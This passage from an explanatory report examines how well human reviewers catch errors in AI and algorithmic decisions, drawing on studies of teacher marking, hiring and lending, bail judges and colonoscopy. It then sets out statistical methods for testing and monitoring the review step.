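Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they thought the AI more competent. But teachers in the same paper rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The effect of the AI label was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. An employer still shouldn't assume that the staff most confident with technology will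 make the best reviewers.

A school that has teachers review marks would need separate catch rates for marks that are too low and marks that are too high, because the low ones hurt the student.

#### Hiring and lending

To study discrimination more directly, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

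The applicants were real people from an earlier stage of the experiment. They had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had done correctly, or how much money the applicant had returned.

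About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and showed them what it favoured.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Human oversight didn't prevent discrimination by the generic AI, even though participants knew that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. With the fair AI, their choices showed less gender bias but no less nationality bias. Italians tended to prefer Italian applicants and Germans to prefer German ones, and participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without.

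Gaudeul and colleagues report in an early conference abstract that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. Participants chose between two applicants, so someone who ignored the AI would agree with it about half the time by chance. If the 55% figure is right, most participants often overruled the AI instead of just copying it, but their overrides didn't remove the discrimination.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Participants in its experiment chose between two people, and the results support the first claim well for that kind of choice. It is less clear how much the results apply to accept-or-reject review, because participants had no output that would stand unless they objected. They also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, which predicted performance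 somewhat better than the fair AI in the researchers' tests.

#### When overrides are unfair

A reviewer can also make a fair machine's results unfair. Suppose an AI shortlists 30% of German applicants and 30% of equally qualified Italian applicants. The reviewer then adds back 10% of the rejected Germans but only 5% of the rejected Italians. The final shortlist includes 37% of the German applicants and 33.5% of the Italians. Each override may look reasonable, so the difference becomes visible only when someone compares the reviewer's overrides across the two groups.

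Clear rules for overriding can reduce this problem. In interviews and workshops after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI. They also said that when their own view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. If an employer wants Anna to reject a profitable but discriminatory recommendation, it should say so in its written instructions and not set targets that penalise her for doing it.

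## Measuring whether the review step works

The law mostly leaves organisations to find out whether their reviewers catch errors. They can test this before launch, while the design is still easy to change. They need to keep measuring afterwards, because the machine, the cases and the reviewers all change.

### A test before launch

The most informative test compares three ways of deciding the same cases: the machine alone, people alone, and the machine with a reviewer. Specialists first determine the correct answers. They have more time than a reviewer gets, and they don't see the machine's outputs, which might influence them.

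No reviewer should judge the same case twice, because they may remember it. Each reviewer can decide half of the cases alone and review the machine's outputs on the other half, while a colleague does the reverse. The machine-alone results are the outputs before review, so they need no extra work.

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Reviewed outputs and machine alone | Whether the reviewer improves the machine's results |
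| Reviewed outputs and people alone | Whether the machine improves people's results |
| People alone and machine alone | Which is better overall, and on which cases people are right and the machine is wrong |

Suppose people alone are right on 70% of cases, the machine alone is right on 90%, and the reviewed outputs are right on 85%. A trial without a machine-alone arm would show augmentation, the rise from 70% to 85% over people working alone, but would miss that review lowers the machine's accuracy by five points. It therefore couldn't test for synergy, which requires the reviewed outputs to be more accurate than both people alone and the machine alone.

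Comparing the same outputs before and after review also makes the test more precise, because only the outputs that went from wrong to right or from right to wrong affect the result:

```
standard error of the net change ≈ √(errors corrected + errors introduced)
```

In the earlier example with a 10% machine error rate, the reviewer corrected 48 errors in 1,000 outputs and introduced 22.5, a net reduction of 25.5 errors. The standard error is about 8.4, so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 42. A test of 1,000 cases is enough to show that this reviewer helps, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

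#### Passing or failing the test

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version for AI agents. The organisation chooses its review rule, such as a confidence threshold, using one set of cases, then tests the rule unchanged on new ones. The rule passes only if the lower confidence bound on accuracy reaches the target. For example, 288 right answers out of 300 is 96%, but the lower bound is about 94%, so the rule would fail a target of 95%. If the organisation then adjusts the rule, it needs new cases for the next test, because otherwise it may pick a rule that did well on the old ones by chance.

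One study tested 16 AI systems that audited hospital records, using 750 cases. Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, had almost the same accuracy without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was presumably a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

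These figures depend on an assumption about how often the human reviewers would be right. Chatrath and colleagues recommend stating that assumption and calculating the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system would still pass. Suppose the target is 92% accuracy overall, and the machine decides 70% of cases alone and gets 95% of those right. Ignoring sampling error, the reviewers have to get at least 85% of the remaining cases right. The organisation can then test whether its reviewers reach 85% on such cases.

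### What to record in use

Once the review step is running, each case should leave a record that lets someone calculate the five rates later:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The machine's output, its stated confidence and the version of the machine | Machine error rate for each version and type of case |
| The reviewer's first judgement, if they made one before seeing the output | Whether the output changed their mind, and in which direction |
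| The verdict, and who gave it | Catch rate and false rejection rate |
| The replacement for a rejected output | Repair rate and damage rate |
| The time taken | Cost of review, and approvals too fast to be real |
| The later outcome, such as an appeal or a missed payment | Whether the final decision was right |

Some outcomes take years to appear, so the organisation may need to keep these records for much longer than the six months the AI Act requires.

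The log doesn't record which accepted outputs were wrong, so specialists have to check a random sample of them. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 outputs in a month and accept 8,950, and later checks show that 600 of their rejections were justified. Specialists check 300 of the accepted outputs and find 13 errors, which suggests that reviewers missed about 390 errors and caught about 61% of all errors. Allowing for sampling error, the share they caught could be anywhere from about 48% to 72%.

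### Why a rejection rate proves little

Managers often watch the rejection rate because they can calculate it without knowing which outputs were right. But like the approval rate for Claude Code, it doesn't show how many errors people catch. The table compares two reviewers on 1,000 outputs from a machine with a 10% error rate. One is the reviewer from the earlier examples (h = 0.60, f = 0.05, r = 0.8, s = 0.5), and the other rejects outputs at random.

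| | Example reviewer | Random rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs rejected | 105 | 105 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 57% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 10.5% |
| Net change in correct outputs | +25.5 | −38.9 |

Both reviewers reject 10.5% of outputs, but only one improves the results. A manager can tell which one by having someone check a sample of each reviewer's rejections. Thirty from each would usually be enough, since about 17 of the first reviewer's would be justified, compared with about three of the second's.

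The rejection rate is still useful as an alarm. If it suddenly halves, something has probably changed, but the rate alone can't show whether the machine improved or the reviewers stopped looking.

### How many errors a reliable measurement needs

Catch rates are hard to measure when the machine makes few errors. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 cases contain about 20 errors. A reviewer who catches 12 has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The same 1,000 cases give a much more precise estimate of the false rejection rate, because 980 of them are correct. If the reviewer rejects 49 of those, the measured rate is 5% and the interval is 3.8% to 6.5%.

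| Errors in the test | Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 40 | 24 | 45% to 74% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

Collecting 200 real errors would take about 10,000 cases with known answers. Planting 200 errors takes much less work. If the organisation plants them in 1% of tasks, so that errors don't seem much more common than they are, five reviewers who each handle 120 tasks a day will see all 200 between them in about seven weeks.

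The narrower interval accounts only for chance. It doesn't allow for planted errors being easier to spot than real ones, or for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The planted set is most likely to lack errors that both the machine and the reviewers overlook, since the organisation may not know they exist.

An organisation can check whether planted errors are too easy to catch by comparing catch rates on planted and real errors. Suppose reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors but only 6 of 20 real ones. The 95% confidence interval for real errors is 15% to 52%, which is below the interval of 53% to 67% for planted ones. The planted errors are then too easy, and the 60% catch rate overstates how well reviewers catch real errors.

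Comparing individual reviewers takes even more data. In the example above, each of the five reviewers sees only 40 planted errors. If 20 equally good reviewers each saw 40 planted errors, the best and worst scores would typically differ by nearly 30 percentage points through luck. An organisation that rewarded or dismissed people based on these scores would mostly be responding to chance.

### Outcomes that appear for only some decisions

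So far, someone could find out whether any output was right. Sometimes the decision itself makes this impossible. If a lender refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine proposes to lend | Outcome visible | No loan, so no outcome |
| Machine proposes to refuse | No loan, so no outcome | Outcome visible |

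The lender can see whether a loan was repaid after the reviewer overturned a refusal, but not whether a loan the reviewer blocked would have been repaid. Comparing default rates among the loans it made doesn't solve the problem, because the reviewer chose those applicants. Similarly, in medicine, Li and Wang (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that data sets limited to patients with complete test results may leave out low-risk thyroid nodules, which matter most for deciding who can safely avoid a biopsy.

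Some of the most careful work on this problem concerns bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and a detained defendant cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence outside jail.

#### Judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

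The researchers tested whether these overrides reduced misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. A lenient judge will see more misconduct simply by releasing more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

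Judges had detained some of the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so each judge saw a similar group. If one judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, the outcomes of that judge's defendants show roughly how all defendants below that score would have behaved if released. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend in outcomes across judges to a release rate of 100%.

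In a study of judges who could overrule an algorithm, overrides increased misconduct by defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The better and worse judges overruled it at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have identified the better judges by tracking override rates alone.

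The random assignment was essential. Without it, using simple best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, the researchers could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The method assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city requires that, but many other decisions don't have a single goal. The method also assumes that the trend across judges would continue up to a judge who released everyone. Although each judge had about 600 cases on average, Angelova and colleagues say that the results for single judges are generally too imprecise to identify the good ones. An organisation can assign cases to its reviewers at random, but with five reviewers instead of the study's 62 judges, it would have very little to extrapolate from.

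#### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see an algorithm's recommendation. The judge could require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data.

The researchers counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe this directly for people given cash bail, but the researchers could compare the number of mistakes in two groups because they randomised whether the judge saw recommendations. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 20 more people are released without cash bail and stay out of trouble in the group where the judge saw recommendations. Both groups should contain about the same number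 of people who would stay out of trouble without cash bail, so about 20 fewer of them must have faced it in that group. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many such people there were.

The recommendations changed some decisions but didn't make them significantly more accurate. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen the recommendation and in about 25% when the judge had.

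The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. If the algorithm would have released someone but the judge required bail, nobody knows what that person would have done without bail. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range for the difference between the algorithm and the judge, but the range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model the researchers tested on the stored cases.

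These results don't necessarily contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. In the Dane County cases where the judge didn't see the algorithm's advice, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36.5% and the judge required cash bail in 25.2%. Part of the algorithm's disadvantage may therefore come from its stricter cut-off, which the county could have changed.

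In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the recommendations and 27% without them, but the difference was not significant. They estimate that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If that is right, even perfectly accurate predictions could have prevented little misconduct. An organisation should therefore check whether its decisions affect the outcome it cares about before spending money to make them more accurate.

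#### What an organisation can do

A lender can test its refusals more directly by approving a small random share of the loans it would otherwise refuse and seeing how many borrowers repay. If it does this for 300 loans that reviewers blocked against the machine's advice, it will learn fairly accurately how often the reviewers were right. The lender will lose money on defaults, so it can limit the test to small loans. Random approval would be unacceptable where one wrong decision could seriously hurt someone. There, the organisation may have to rely on independent experts' judgement of the same files, which is weaker evidence because the experts may make the same mistakes as the reviewers.

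### Changes over time

A good result before launch may no longer hold if the machine or the cases change. Reviewers may also get worse, or improve with practice, as participants in the DeepMind study did.

To work out which of these has happened, an organisation can keep a set of past cases with known answers and run each new version of the machine on them. If the machine does as well as before on the old cases but worse on recent ones, the cases have probably changed. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors of the same difficulty, the reviewers have probably changed. Some of the past cases and planted errors should be new with each version, so that both sets stay realistic and unfamiliar.

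Small declines in the catch rate are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 50%, an organisation needs about 390 planted errors before the change and another 390 after it. Most organisations will have to combine results from all their reviewers over several months.

Outside pressure can also change how people review without making them better at it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon after, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

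#### Loss of skill among doctors

The Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct evidence here that working with AI may weaken people's own skills. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. According to The Decoder, 19 experienced doctors at four centres performed the study's 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some before AI became routine there and some after.

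The detection rate in these unaided procedures fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer people per 1,000 patients. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

The fall is large enough to matter, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or working conditions may explain some of it. It also involved only one AI system. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

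The result is about how people work without AI, not how they review its outputs. To check whether its own reviewers are losing skill, an organisation can have them decide some cases without the machine every few months and compare the results with those from before launch.

### When to retrain, reroute or stop

The organisation should decide in advance which results will lead to which changes. Otherwise, a manager who likes the review step can ask for more data whenever the results are bad.

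| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss many errors and also reject many correct outputs | Retrain them or show them better evidence |
| Reviewers miss errors but rarely reject correct outputs | Check whether their cut-off suits the error rate and the costs, and explain those costs to them |
| Some reviewers catch a kind of error that others miss | Have them teach the others what they look for |
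| Review improves one kind of output and worsens another | Send only the first kind to reviewers |
| Review worsens the results even after these changes | Stop, unless the review serves another purpose |

Retraining is most promising when people can learn from clear examples. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that telling people the right answer after each case helps them judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. When errors are rare, it is safer to give this feedback in practice sessions with many errors than on live cases. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed their judges, the more accurate ones said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the less accurate ones to demographic factors such as race. The researchers suggest teaching judges to focus on the relevant factors, but they didn't test this. After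 any retraining, the organisation should test reviewers on errors they haven't seen.

When an organisation is deciding whether to remove the review step, the confidence interval matters more than the measured figure. In the earlier example with a 2% machine error rate, the reviewer made the results worse by 14.9 outputs in 1,000. With a test of that size, the interval runs from a loss of about 3 outputs in 1,000 to a loss of about 26, so the organisation can be fairly confident that review does harm and should change or end it.

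Showing that a reviewer helps a good machine can be much harder. With the best cut-off, the same reviewer gains only 1.7 correct outputs in 1,000, and a test would need about 12,500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Many organisations will never have that many cases, so their rules should say what happens when the result is unclear. If mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, it makes sense to stop reviewing unless there is evidence that it helps. If a missed error could be disastrous, it makes more sense to continue until there is evidence that reviewers don't catch such errors. If the law requires review but the review is ineffective, the organisation can either redesign the step or stop using the machine.

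An organisation that is unsure whether to end review can stop reviewing a random half of the outputs for a few months and compare the two halves. If it then ends all review, it should keep auditing a random sample. The example reviewer breaks even when about 5% of outputs are wrong, not counting the time review takes. Finding 23 or more errors in an audit of 300 outputs would be good evidence that the machine's error rate has risen above that level. The reviewers will be out of practice by then, so the organisation should test them again before relying on them.
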